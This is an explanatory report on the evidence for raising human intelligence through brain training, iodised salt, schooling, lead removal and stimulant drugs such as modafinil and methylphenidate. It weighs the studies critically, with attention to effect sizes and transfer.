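# Raising human intelligence with drugs, brain devices, genetics and AI: what works and who could have it within decades

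## What it means to raise human intelligence, and how a gain is measured

Intelligence amplification, or cognitive enhancement, is the use of technology to improve how well people reason, remember, learn and solve problems. The methods include drugs, electrical stimulation of the brain, implanted electrodes, choosing embryos by genetic test, and computer programs that take over part of the mental work. Some everyday practices are related, such as drinking coffee to stay alert and schools' efforts to improve concentration and critical thinking. Most of the newer methods are experimental, and the quality of the evidence for them in healthy people varies widely.

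The idea of amplifying intelligence by machine took shape in the 1950s. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the British psychiatrist Ashby (1956) compared intelligence with physical strength. Humanity gained mechanical power from James Watt's steam engine, not from breeding stronger labourers. The engine let one person direct a large external source of energy with little effort, and Ashby thought engineers could do something similar for problem-solving. In a passage quoted in TIME's *Intelligence Amplifier*, he remarked that a long enough random sequence contains all the answers. The hard part is therefore selecting the right one, and a machine might do much of the selecting.

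Douglas Engelbart, who worked at the Stanford Research Institute in California, was more interested in the person using the tools. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) is about the whole system formed by a person and their tools, concepts and methods. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963) describes the goal as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and derive a solution.

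By the 2000s the field included much more than computers. In *Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), Bostrom and Sandberg surveyed education, memory techniques, drugs, magnetic stimulation of the brain, genetic modification, nutrition in pregnancy, software and brain implants. They judged that computing had so far produced the most dramatic advances, and that nearly all the deliberately engineered biological methods were still experimental. They expected many techniques to be weaker than their promoters claimed, but thought it very unlikely that all of them would fail.

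### Treatment, enhancement and assistance

Bostrom and Sandberg define cognitive enhancement as "the amplification or extension of core capacities of the mind". Unlike treatment, which repairs a specific defect such as a memory disorder, enhancement improves a capacity without repairing anything in particular. An enhanced person can still be less able than someone with a disorder. For example, someone with a naturally poor memory could take an enhancing drug and still remember less than a person with early Alzheimer's disease who started with a very good memory. Some cases are hard to classify. Vitamin and mineral supplements have raised nonverbal test scores in some children, but Bostrom and Sandberg suspect that the supplements were correcting undiagnosed deficiencies.

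The distinction still matters for interpreting the evidence, because a result in patients may not carry over to healthy people. Cochlear implants, for example, restore some hearing to deaf people, but that is no reason to expect them to help people who already hear well.

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task while using a drug, device or tool, and unaided performance is how well the same person does it once the aid is gone. A clerk with a calculator does arithmetic very well, but years of using it may leave the clerk's mental arithmetic better, worse or unchanged. Engelbart's programme, of which AI assistants are the current form, aimed mainly to improve assisted performance, because he treated the person and the tools as one system. Good assisted performance may be enough for someone who always has the tool, but it is less likely to be enough for someone who has to judge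 whether the tool's answer is right.

### IQ, general intelligence and effect size

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look different. Psychologists call the common factor behind this pattern general intelligence, or *g*. No single test measures it directly, so an IQ score estimates it by combining results from several tests, such as vocabulary, reasoning with patterns, memory and speed. Test designers set the population average at 100 and the standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of spread, at 15 points. A score of 115 is one SD above average, at about the 84th percentile, and 130 is at about the 98th.

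Bostrom and Sandberg distinguish crystallised intelligence, the stock of knowledge and learned methods, from fluid intelligence, the general ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Crystallised intelligence is much easier to improve, and schools roughly do this when they teach multiplication.

Researchers who test an enhancement usually report the result as an effect size, the difference the treatment makes, measured in standard deviations (SD). Suppose a group trains for a month and its average test score rises by 5 points, while an untrained comparison group gains 2 points simply from taking the test twice. If individual scores have an SD of 15 points, the effect size is (5 − 2) ÷ 15, or 0.2. On the IQ scale, which also has an SD of 15, that is 3 points, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

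This conversion is valid only if the gain extends beyond the test used to measure it. Imagine an IQ battery of ten equally weighted tests, in which any two tests correlate at 0.5. If a training programme raises the score on only one of them by 0.2 SD, the combined IQ score rises by about 0.4 points. If the programme raises *g* itself by 0.2 SD, all ten scores go up a little and the combined score rises by about 2.9 points. An effect of 0.2 on a single memory test could reflect either kind of gain, so anyone who reports it as "3 IQ points" is assuming that *g* rose.

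The participants also have to vary as much as the general population does. Many experiments recruit university students, whose abilities vary less. If the IQ scores in such a sample have an SD of 10 points, an effect of 0.2 SD equals 2 points.

### Brain training and the problem of transfer

Commercial brain training shows what goes wrong when people skip these conditions. The products turn laboratory tests of memory, attention or speed into games that get harder as the player improves. The reasoning is that, since scores on such tests predict success at school and work, practising the tests should improve the underlying ability, which should in turn improve the rest of life. This depends on transfer, which is improvement on tasks other than the one trained. Transfer is called near when those tasks resemble the trained one and far when they don't. A rise in general intelligence would have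 to show up as far transfer.

Scientists have disagreed publicly about whether brain training works. In October 2014 more than 70 of them signed an open letter saying that no compelling evidence supported brain games as a remedy for cognitive decline. Two months later 133 scientists and therapists signed a reply that cited dozens of randomised trials. In *Do “Brain-Training” Programs Work?* (2016), Simons, Boot and colleagues examined the peer-reviewed intervention studies that the leading companies cited on their own websites, presumably the companies' best evidence. They found extensive evidence that people improve on the tasks they train, less evidence that they improve on closely related tasks, and little evidence that they improve on distantly related tasks or in everyday life. None of the studies met all the design standards that the reviewers considered essential. Also in 2016, Lumos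 Labs, the maker of the Lumosity games, paid $2 million to settle a US Federal Trade Commission charge of deceptive advertising.

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) pooled earlier meta-analyses covering 21,968 participants to measure how far the gains from cognitive training transfer to other tasks. The best-studied programmes train working memory, the ability to hold and use information over a few seconds. They improved scores on other memory tests by an average of 0.30 standard deviations. On reasoning, language and other distant tasks the average was 0.12, which would be just under 2 IQ points if it were real. Sala and colleagues then kept only the studies whose control groups did some other demanding activity, which removes most of the placebo effect, and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The effect on other memory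 tests fell to 0.19 and the effect on distant tasks to 0.01. Including chess, music lessons and video games did not change the conclusion that training has almost no effect on distant tasks.

Small samples help explain why the early studies looked so promising. The typical study had about 20 people per group, enough to reliably detect only a very large effect of around 0.9 SD, or more than 13 IQ points from a few weeks of practice. Sala and colleagues calculate that detecting a more believable effect of 0.3 SD would take about 175 people per group, and almost no studies had that many. Much of the success that small studies reported was probably chance.

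Better-designed trials have mostly had the same result. Sutton, Catling and colleagues (2025), in *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?*, assigned 103 healthy adults aged 60 to 84 to play either Peak, a commercial brain-training app, or card and board games on a phone, for at least 15 minutes a day over three months. The Peak group got better at every game it trained on, but did no better than the other group on the researchers' own tests of memory, speed, attention and language. One of those tests closely resembled a game in the app, so the trial did not find even near transfer.

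The most interesting evidence on the other side comes from ACTIVE, a US trial that enrolled 2,802 people aged 65 and over in 1998 and 1999. The researchers randomly assigned them to memory training, reasoning training, computerised speed training or no training. Each course had ten sessions over five or six weeks, and a random subset of those who completed at least eight sessions received boosters 11 and 35 months after the start. Ten years later, people who trained in speed or reasoning were still better at those skills. Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, then searched the insurance records of 2,021 participants for diagnoses of dementia up to 2019.

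Doctors had diagnosed dementia in 48.7% of the untrained group and 43.6% of the speed-training group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Memory and reasoning training had no clear effect either. But among people who received speed training with boosters, the rate of diagnosis over time was about 25% lower than in the untrained group (95% confidence interval 5% to 41% lower).

That subgroup result is weaker than it looks. Only people who had completed most of the course could receive boosters, while the untrained group included everyone, so the untrained group may have been in poorer health, as the statistician Baptiste Leurent pointed out. The fairer comparison is between finishers randomly assigned to receive boosters and finishers randomly assigned not to, which gives a reduction of 19%, with an interval from 0% to 34%. The researchers also ran more than 20 statistical tests,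 only two of which favoured the training, according to Being Patient's *Can Brain Training Reduce Dementia Risk 20 Years Later?* One co-author owns stock in the company that sells the speed-training software.

Delaying a dementia diagnosis would be valuable, but it is different from raising intelligence. Gross, Rebok and Boot, two of whom worked on ACTIVE, accept in *Novel Findings Two Decades Following Cognitive Training* (2019) that this kind of training usually fails to transfer to untrained abilities or everyday functioning.

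### Why a small average gain can matter

A gain of a few IQ points is hard to notice in one person, whose score can vary by that much from day to day, but it can make a large difference across a population. IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100, and about 2.3% of people score above 130. If everyone gained 5 points, the average would rise to 105. A score of 130 would then be 1.67 standard deviations above the average instead of 2, and about 4.8% of people would score higher than that. In a country with 100 million adults, the number scoring above 130 would rise from 2.3 million to 4.8 million.

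The calculation assumes that everyone gains equally. The same rise in the average can come from quite different patterns, as the following arithmetic shows.

| Who gains | Average IQ | Share below 70 | Share above 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Everyone gains 5 points | 105 | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Only people below 100 gain, by 10 points each | 105 | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Only people above 100 gain, by 10 points each | 105 | 2.3% | 9.1% |

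### Four questions for any method

The value of any proposed method depends partly on whether it works in healthy people, whether it improves abilities beyond the one researchers trained or treated, and whether the gain lasts after the drug wears off, the current stops or the course ends. Brain training is unusual in that its gains can last for a decade but hardly spread to other abilities.

In this report, a method is widely available when most adults in most countries could get it at a price they can afford and many of them use it. A cheap app might meet the price condition but still have few users. A surgical implant that costs as much as a car would meet neither condition.

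For many methods, the size and sometimes the direction of the effect depend on how well the person performed beforehand, which is called baseline dependence. Bostrom and Sandberg noticed this pattern in studies of modafinil, a drug for narcolepsy, and of drugs that act on the brain chemical dopamine, where people who started with lower scores improved more. They suggested that this might hold for many enhancers. Such drugs would move a population towards the distribution in the third row of the table, with fewer people at the bottom and no more than before at the top.

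## Gains that whole populations have already had from iodised salt and schooling

The benefit of iodised salt depends heavily on how much iodine people already get. It can greatly improve the mental development of children whose mothers would otherwise be severely short of iodine, but it does little for people who already get enough. In 2020, 88% of the world's people used it, according to Zimmermann and Andersson. Schooling and the removal of lead from petrol have raised test scores on a similar scale.

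### Iodine and the developing brain

The thyroid, a gland in the neck, needs iodine to make its hormones. Before and shortly after birth, these hormones help new nerve cells move into place, connect and grow the insulation that speeds their signals. For roughly the first half of pregnancy, the fetus makes little thyroid hormone and relies on its mother's. If she eats too little iodine, she may not make enough for both of them. In the worst cases the child develops cretinism, which involves severe intellectual disability and stunted growth.

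The *National Report on Biochemical Indicators of Diet and Nutrition* (2026), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), identifies pregnancy and the first two years of life as the critical period for iodine intake. Switching to iodised salt in adulthood therefore can't reverse the effects of iodine deficiency in the womb. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends 15 to 40 parts of iodine per million parts of salt. At 30 parts per million, a teaspoon of salt (about 5 grams) supplies the 150 micrograms of iodine an adult needs each day.

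The United States began iodising salt in 1924, when the Morton Salt Company started selling it nationwide. In *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency* (2017), the economists Feyrer, Politi and Weil used the speed of that change to estimate its effect on intelligence. Soil and water contain much less iodine in some parts of the country than in others. The economists identified the areas that had been short of iodine from First World War army doctors' records of how many recruits from each area had goitre, a swelling of the thyroid that iodine deficiency causes. They then looked at men born just before and just after 1924 who enlisted in the Second World War.

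The researchers didn't have the men's test scores, but they knew which men the Army had sent to its Air Forces, which took a larger share of the high scorers. In areas with little natural iodine, men born after iodisation were more likely to go to the Air Forces than men born before it, and the change was larger than in areas with plenty of iodine. The comparison matters because anything that improved the whole country at once, such as better schools, would have helped both kinds of area.

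Feyrer, Politi and Weil estimate that iodisation raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population. The national average gain was about 3.5 points, nearly all of which must have come from that quarter, since a 15-point gain in a quarter of the population raises the overall average by 3.75 points. The economists had to convert Army assignments into test scores, so these estimates are less certain than direct measurements would be. Iodisation also caused a sharp rise in deaths from thyroid disease, mostly among older people in the deficient areas, whose bodies had adapted to having little iodine.

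Adhvaryu, Bednar and colleagues compared earnings in a similar way in *When It Rains It Pours*. People whose mothers had access to iodised salt during pregnancy earned 11% more as adults than slightly older people from the same kind of area, after allowing for the trend in places that had never lacked iodine. Young women accounted for most of the effect, whereas the Army records cover only men, so the earnings result supports the idea that iodine mattered but can't confirm the 15 points.

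Correcting a mild iodine shortage is unlikely to bring gains like these. Severe deficiency clearly reduces thyroid hormone production, but the CDC report cites a 2025 meta-analysis that found no clear link between mild-to-moderate deficiency and thyroid function.

### What a year of school adds

Children who score higher on intelligence tests tend to stay in school longer, so the higher IQs of educated people do not by themselves show that school raises IQ. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, pooled studies that used three ways around this problem, covering 42 datasets and more than 600,000 people.

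In some of the studies, people took tests in childhood and again decades later, so researchers could compare those who had the same early score but different amounts of schooling. But a childhood test measures ability imperfectly, so some of the original difference in ability between the groups probably remains.

Other studies used changes in the law. In the 1960s Norway added two years of compulsory schooling, and its municipalities made the switch at different times. Nearly all young men later took an intelligence test for military service. Brinch and Galloway compared men from places that had and hadn't yet switched, and estimated a gain of about 3.7 IQ points per extra year of schooling. Such reforms affect only people who would otherwise have left school at the minimum age, so the gain for a student deciding whether to do a doctorate could be quite different.

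The remaining studies used birthday cutoffs for starting school. Two children born a few days apart, on either side of the cutoff, are almost the same age, but one has had a year more school. Researchers estimate how much scores rise with age within a year group, and attribute the extra rise between year groups to schooling.

| How the studies isolated the effect of school | IQ points per extra year | After one correction for publication bias | Average age when tested |
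|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing people with the same early test score | 1.2 | 1.1 | 63 |
| Changes in compulsory schooling | 2.1 | 1.4 | 48 |
| Birthday cutoffs | 5.2 | 4.2 | 10 |

The average across all three is 3.4 points, but the three are not closely comparable. The birthday studies tested children who were still in school, and nearly half of their tests covered material that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic. The gain was 6.2 points on those tests and 3.8 on the others. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no birthday study that checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood, so 1 to 2 points per year is a better estimate of the lasting effect. In the studies of legal changes, the gain did not appear to shrink with age, even among people around 70. In the studies that controlled for early scores, it shrank from about 2.2 points at age 18 to 0.5 at age 83.

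Nobody knows whether the gains add up from year to year. Twelve years of school at 3.4 points each would add 41 points, which is hard to believe, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob expect the benefit of each extra year to diminish eventually. Even so, they call education the "most consistent, robust, and durable method" yet found for raising intelligence.

It is less clear whether schooling raises *g*. Most of the studies reported scores on particular tests, so the meta-analysis couldn't separate a rise in *g* from a rise in several narrower skills. An earlier study by Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) tested this directly in about 1,100 Scots who took intelligence tests at age 11 and again at about 70. The results best fitted a model in which schooling improved specific skills but not *g*. The study covered only one group from one country, but it is a reason not to treat a point gained from schooling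 as equal to a point of general intelligence.

School still compares well with brain training, which barely improved performance on unfamiliar tasks in the best-controlled trials. In the studies of legal changes, an extra year of school raised scores by 1.8 points (0.12 standard deviations) on tests of things schools don't directly teach. But school takes far longer than a training app and covers far more.

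### Taking lead out of petrol

Lead damages the developing brain, and for much of the twentieth century oil companies added it to petrol to make engines run smoothly. WHO's *Lead poisoning* (2026) identifies no safe level of exposure. Blood levels as low as 3.5 micrograms per decilitre may be associated with lower intelligence in children.

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated how many IQ points Americans had lost to childhood lead exposure. They used blood measurements from 11,616 children in national surveys from 1976 to 2016, and estimated levels for earlier years, back to 1940, from petrol sales. They then applied an existing estimate of how many IQ points a child loses at each level of lead. Americans alive in 2015 had lost an estimated 824 million points, or 2.6 per person. People born between 1966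 and 1970 lost the most, an average of 5.9 points.

These figures cover lead from every source, though petrol was the main one from the 1940s to the late 1980s. They also rest on the assumption that the link between lead and IQ in earlier studies is entirely causal. If poverty explains part of that link, because poor children are exposed to more lead and also score lower for other reasons, the true loss is smaller.

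Governments removed leaded petrol gradually. The journalist Clare Wilson reported that the United States banned it for road vehicles in 1996 and Britain in 2000. Nearly every American born in the early 1970s had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood as a small child, compared with 1.4% of those born from 2011 to 2015.

### The long rise in test scores, and its reversal

When a publisher revises an IQ test, it resets the average to 100 using a new sample of people. People who take both versions usually score higher on the older one because average performance rose between the two. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, the political scientist who documented it in the 1980s. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*, a study of Austrian pilots and air traffic controllers, gives the usual estimate of about 3 points per decade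 for most of the twentieth century. Scores rose by 3 to 4 points per decade on fluid reasoning and by 2 on crystallised knowledge.

If scores rose 3 points per decade, an average person from 1930 would score 79 by the standards of 2000, about the 8th percentile. It seems unlikely that half of all adults in 1930 had serious trouble reasoning, so part of the rise probably reflects skills and habits that the tests reward and modern life teaches, such as sorting things into abstract categories.

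If *g* had risen, the biggest gains should be on the tests that measure *g* best. *To g or Not to g?* (2026) examined this in 1,187 children who took three successive versions of a standard IQ test between 1957 and 1999. Scores on puzzle-like tests rose more than their link with *g* would predict, and scores on verbal tests rose less. In Austria, scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between different tests weakened, according to *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*. So people seem to have improved at particular kinds of thinking, to differing degrees, more than at thinking in general.

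The usual explanations for the rise in scores are better nutrition around birth, better medical care and more schooling. Iodised salt could account for a little over one decade's worth of the American gains. Falling lead exposure can't explain the rise before the 1970s, because children's exposure was increasing then. Without lead, scores might have risen even faster.

In several rich countries, test scores have now stopped rising or begun to fall. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* (2026) reviews conscripts' scores. Norwegian scores rose until the mid-1990s, when arithmetic and vocabulary scores began to fall sharply. Finnish scores rose from 1988 to 1997 and then declined, and Danish scores were falling by the early 2000s.

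The decline also appears within families, so its cause must be something in the environment. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) compared Norwegian brothers and found that scores rose, and later fell, from older to younger brothers about as much as they did in the country as a whole. A change in which families have children, or in who immigrates, could not produce that pattern. This is the strongest evidence against the view, held by some researchers, that scores fell because less intelligent people had more children.

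The cause of the reported decline is unsettled. People may be getting less practice at calculation because they now leave it to digital devices. The tests may also have aged. A vocabulary question gets harder as its words fall out of use, even if young people know as many words as their parents did. The Nordic review cites recent work on Norwegian conscripts that attributes much of the change to shifts in the tests and to people specialising in different mental skills. If that is right, some of the reported decline is not a loss of intelligence, and some of the earlier rise was probably not a gain.

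### Why these measures spread, and where they stop

Salt iodisation reached most of the world because it is cheap and easy for consumers to adopt. Friesen, Free and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of large-scale food fortification programmes on micronutrient inadequacies*, estimate that all current programmes that add nutrients to salt, flour, oil and rice cost $0.18 per person a year. Factories add the nutrients to food that people already buy, so consumers hardly have to change what they do, according to GAIN (2026), a nutrition charity. Laws have also done much to spread iodised salt, which 124 countries required in 2020.

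Lead removal also needs no effort from the people it protects, but it depends on governments regulating companies. Schooling is expensive and takes years of each pupil's time, but it became nearly universal because governments paid for it and made children attend. An expensive method that demands effort can therefore reach almost everyone, though it takes decades of public spending.

Each measure also has a limit. Once the thyroid has enough iodine, more does not improve the brain, and too much can cause goitre and other thyroid problems. Zimmermann and Andersson counted 13 countries with excessive intake in 2020. Similarly, reducing lead exposure can't help a child who has none. The health measures therefore mostly help people who start out worse off, and a country that has already adopted them can't expect the same gain twice. That may be one reason the Flynn effect has slowed in rich countries,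 although it wouldn't explain why scores have fallen.

Many people have still not had these gains. Friesen and colleagues estimate that 473 million people get too little iodine, and that 3.8 billion would if no country added it to food. These figures come from a model, and for most countries the researchers had to fill in missing data on how much salt meets the legal standard. The number of countries with insufficient iodine fell from 110 in 1993 to 19 in 2017, then rose to 21 in 2020, according to the health-policy site PEAH. Most surveys test schoolchildren, but deficiency matters most in pregnant women, and the Iodine Global Network warns that fewer countries have adequate levels among them. Even in the United States, women of reproductive age are now on the borderline of mild deficiency, according to a CDC factsheet (2026).

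Lead is the larger remaining problem. About one child in three worldwide, or up to 800 million, has at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, according to UNICEF and Pure Earth's *The toxic truth*. Sources now include car battery recycling, old paint and contaminated soil, and as of January 2024 only 48% of countries had binding limits on lead in paint. EHN's *Lead exposure still stunts cognitive development in children worldwide* reports an estimate that the world's children lose 765 million IQ points a year to lead. With roughly 135 million babies born each year, that is between 5 and 6 points per child, about as much as the worst-affected Americans lost to lead in the 1960s.

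## Modafinil and methylphenidate in healthy adults

Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (Ritalin) for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and modafinil for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day. Some healthy people take these drugs to study or work better. A pill acts on an adult brain for some hours, so any gain is in assisted performance, unlike the lasting difference that iodised salt makes to a brain that is still forming. In rested adults the gains are small. They show up on some tests of memory and attention but have been hard to find on more complex tasks. People who are short of sleep benefit more.

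### Why a higher dose can make thinking worse

Nerve cells signal by releasing chemical messengers, and transporter proteins then pump much of each messenger back into the cells. Methylphenidate blocks the transporters for two messengers, dopamine and noradrenaline, so more of both stays outside the cells. Modafinil blocks the dopamine transporter, but more weakly. Modafinil probably keeps people awake this way, because mice bred without that transporter do not become more alert on the drug, according to *Functional neuroanatomy of dopaminergic arousal systems*.

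Dopamine and noradrenaline both matter a great deal in the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead that people use to plan, reason and hold things in mind. *Neuromodulation of prefrontal cortex cognitive function in primates* (Cools and Arnsten, 2021) describes how they work in monkeys. Certain cells preserve the memory of a cue by exciting one another, which keeps them firing for several seconds after the cue disappears. A moderate amount of dopamine strengthens the connections between these cells, but a large amount opens potassium channels beside the connections, which weakens them and reduces the firing. At moderate levels, noradrenaline attaches mainly to a type of receptor that strengthens the connections. At the high levels that come with stress, it also attaches to a type that weakens them.

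A graph of performance against the level of either messenger therefore looks like an upside-down U. Fatigue puts people on the left side of the curve, and severe stress puts them on the right. Suppose the ideal level of dopamine is 10 units, performance falls equally on either side of it, and a pill adds 4 units. Someone who starts at 5 moves to 9 and does better. Someone who starts at 8 moves to 12, which is just as far from the ideal, and gains nothing. Someone who starts at 9 moves to 13 and does worse. The pill helps only people who start below the ideal by more than half of what it adds, in this case 2 units. A smaller dose would help the person at 8.

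This is the usual explanation for baseline dependence. Cools and Arnsten report that bromocriptine, which activates a different dopamine receptor, has improved thinking in people with poor working memory and worsened it in people with good working memory. But it is hard to tell where a given person is on the curve. Small brain-scan studies had suggested that people with better working memory produce more dopamine, so researchers often used a memory test as a stand-in for dopamine level. In a much larger group, van den Bosch, Hezemans and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for absence of links between striatal dopamine synthesis capacity*, found evidence that this link does not exist. A memory test may still predict who benefits from a drug, but probably not by measuring dopamine.

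The curve also differs between mental tasks. In rats, raising dopamine activity above normal does not seem to impair the ability to switch from one rule to another, according to Floresco (2013), *Prefrontal dopamine and behavioral flexibility*.

### What the laboratory trials found

Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) give the most detailed pooled estimates in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* They combined 47 placebo-controlled studies of single doses in healthy adults who had slept normally, and analysed each drug separately. The table gives their results in standard deviations.

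| Drug | Studies | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Tests with a clear gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.32 | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), holding back a response (0.27) |
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.21 | Updating what is in working memory (0.28) |
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | 0.21 | −0.06 to 0.47 | None |

Even if these gains extended to general intelligence, they would be only about 3 IQ points for methylphenidate and 2 for modafinil. Most participants were in their twenties. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019), which pooled 19 placebo-controlled trials, also put modafinil's effect at about 0.1 standard deviations.

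The real effects may be smaller still, because Roberts and colleagues could not get usable data from 22 further papers, many of which reported no effect. The estimated gain in recall comes from only four studies, and the gain in holding back a response loses statistical significance if any one of several studies is left out.

Roberts and colleagues found the same average effect on thinking for dextroamphetamine, the main ingredient of the ADHD drug Adderall, as for methylphenidate. The interval around the dextroamphetamine estimate is wider because there were fewer studies and their results varied more. These results don't support their firm conclusion that dextroamphetamine does not improve thinking and that researchers can probably stop studying it for this purpose.

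Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, used the same tests for three drugs, which makes their effects easier to compare than results from studies that use different tests. They randomly assigned 48 healthy men to three groups of 16, which received 20 mg of methylphenidate, 200 mg of modafinil or 200 mg of caffeine, roughly the caffeine in two cups of coffee. Each man took his group's drug on one day and a placebo on another, about a week apart. Neither the men nor the researchers knew which pill was which.

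Methylphenidate clearly improved memory after a delay. The men studied 72 words, and a day later they remembered an average of 20.7 if they had learned them on the drug and 14.1 if on the placebo. Small trials tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, but this large difference fits the pooled result for recall. An earlier meta-analysis that combined methylphenidate with amphetamine found a bigger gain in memory after a long delay (0.45) than after a short one (0.20). The drugs may help the brain store what it has just learned.

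Caffeine shortened reaction times on a test of sustained attention. Modafinil had no reliable effect on any measure. Repantis and colleagues also gave the men visual puzzles that require working out a pattern, the part of the battery closest to a test of fluid intelligence. None of the three drugs clearly improved scores on the puzzles.

### Exams, chess and knapsacks

In *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025) gave 75 university students 35 minutes to study four short texts on topics such as Norse settlements and naval warfare, then tested them on the texts a day later. One group took 20 mg of methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and the rest took only placebos.

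The placebo group averaged 37.8 points out of 72. Students who took the drug before studying averaged 39.4, and those who took it before the exam averaged 40.9. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. With about 25 students per group, taking the drug before the exam could have had any effect from a slight loss to a gain of nearly one standard deviation, so the paper's title claims more than the trial can show. A trial this small would usually miss a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, like the one in the pooled laboratory studies.

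Chess gives a more precise measure, because each player can play many games. *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues, 2017) tested 39 male tournament players. On each of four days, a player took two doses of methylphenidate, modafinil, caffeine or placebo and played twenty 15-minute games against a computer program adjusted to his strength. Across all 3,059 games, none of the drugs improved the results. On all three drugs, players thought for longer and more often ran out of time and lost.

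The researchers then removed the games lost on time. In the remaining 2,876 games, players scored better on modafinil and methylphenidate than on placebo. ECNP's *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017) reports that Klaus Lieb, who led the trial, compared the gain to having the white pieces in every game. Playing white gives a player about a 5% better chance of winning, according to the same article.

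This second analysis is less reliable than the first. The drugs caused some of the losses on time, so leaving those games out removes part of the harm while keeping the benefit. Games lost on time are also probably the difficult ones, and removing more of them from the drug days makes those days look better. The result suggests the drugs might help in slower games. To test that, researchers would have to give players more time.

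More time didn't help in the most discouraging trial. Elizabeth Bowman, Peter Bossaerts and colleagues gave 40 healthy people in Melbourne methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine and placebo in four sessions a week apart. MedPage Today gives the doses as 30 mg of methylphenidate, 200 mg of modafinil and 15 mg of dextroamphetamine. The participants worked on knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. This is hard because picking the most valuable item can rule out a better combination of smaller ones. Participants had up to four minutes for each attempt, according to the University of Melbourne's *‘Smart drugs’ make you worse at solving complex problems, new study finds*.

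On the drugs, people took longer, moved more items in and out of the knapsack and got slightly worse answers. Methylphenidate made them take about 50% longer than placebo. People who did best on placebo declined the most, according to the University of Cambridge. Those whose moves were among the most productive 25% on placebo often fell into the bottom 25% on methylphenidate, while weaker participants improved only occasionally and slightly.

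Chance could produce part of this apparent inverted U. The top performers on any one day have usually had some luck, and they tend to do worse the next time whatever they take. Each person had only one placebo session, so the trial can't show how much the best performers would have dropped between two days without drugs. The inverted U also predicts that weaker participants should improve, but they didn't. A simpler reading is that the drugs made most people try harder without improving their choices.

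*Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* also reports an effect on effort. In its double-blind trial, 100 volunteers learned better on methylphenidate and were less put off by mental effort. Extra persistence helps with memorising or boring tasks, but on a knapsack problem it can mean more time spent shuffling items without a plan.

### Rested and tired people

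Roberts and colleagues pooled studies that excluded people who had lost sleep, the group the drugs help most. A systematic review cited by Repantis and colleagues found that modafinil keeps sleep-deprived people awake and, to some extent, improves their thinking compared with a placebo. But repeated doses did not stop people's thinking from getting worse over a long period without sleep, according to *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy*.

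Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, found a similar difference in everyday life, though in children. They analysed brain scans, test scores and school grades from 5,795 American children aged 8 to 11, of whom 337 had taken a prescription stimulant that morning. Children with ADHD who took stimulants had better results than those who did not. Children who slept too little also had better grades if they took a stimulant, matching well-rested children who did not take one. Children without ADHD who slept enough did no better on the drugs, although all the children who took them reacted faster on a memory task.

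The scans may explain why. Children on stimulants had different activity in brain areas related to wakefulness and reward expectation, and the pattern resembled that of children who had slept longer. Kay and colleagues found no clear difference in the networks that direct attention. They conclude that the drugs make people more awake and dull tasks seem more worthwhile, rather than improving attention directly.

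The researchers did not assign these children to take stimulants, so other differences between the families could account for part of the result. They confirmed the main brain changes by giving methylphenidate to five healthy adults, but that small trial provides no evidence about grades. If the finding holds for adults, it could explain why many users believe the drugs work while controlled trials find little benefit. Users often take them when tired, whereas researchers usually ask participants to arrive well rested.

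Sleeping more would then give many people much of the same benefit. *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a 2015 review, concluded that drugs were no more effective for healthy people than methods such as sleep and exercise.

### Would evolution have left an easy gain?

Some writers think we should expect these weak results. If a small chemical change could make people much cleverer without drawbacks, a mutation with the same effect would probably have appeared and spread. A mutation that reduced the number of dopamine transporters, for example, would act a little like a permanent dose of methylphenidate. They conclude that any simple way to greatly increase intelligence probably had drawbacks that made it a disadvantage for our ancestors. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called this idea Algernon's law, after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically increased intelligence does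 not last.

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Bostrom and Sandberg take the argument seriously but use it to separate promising proposals from unpromising ones. They ask why humans have not already evolved each proposed enhancement, and consider it more likely to work if there is a good answer.

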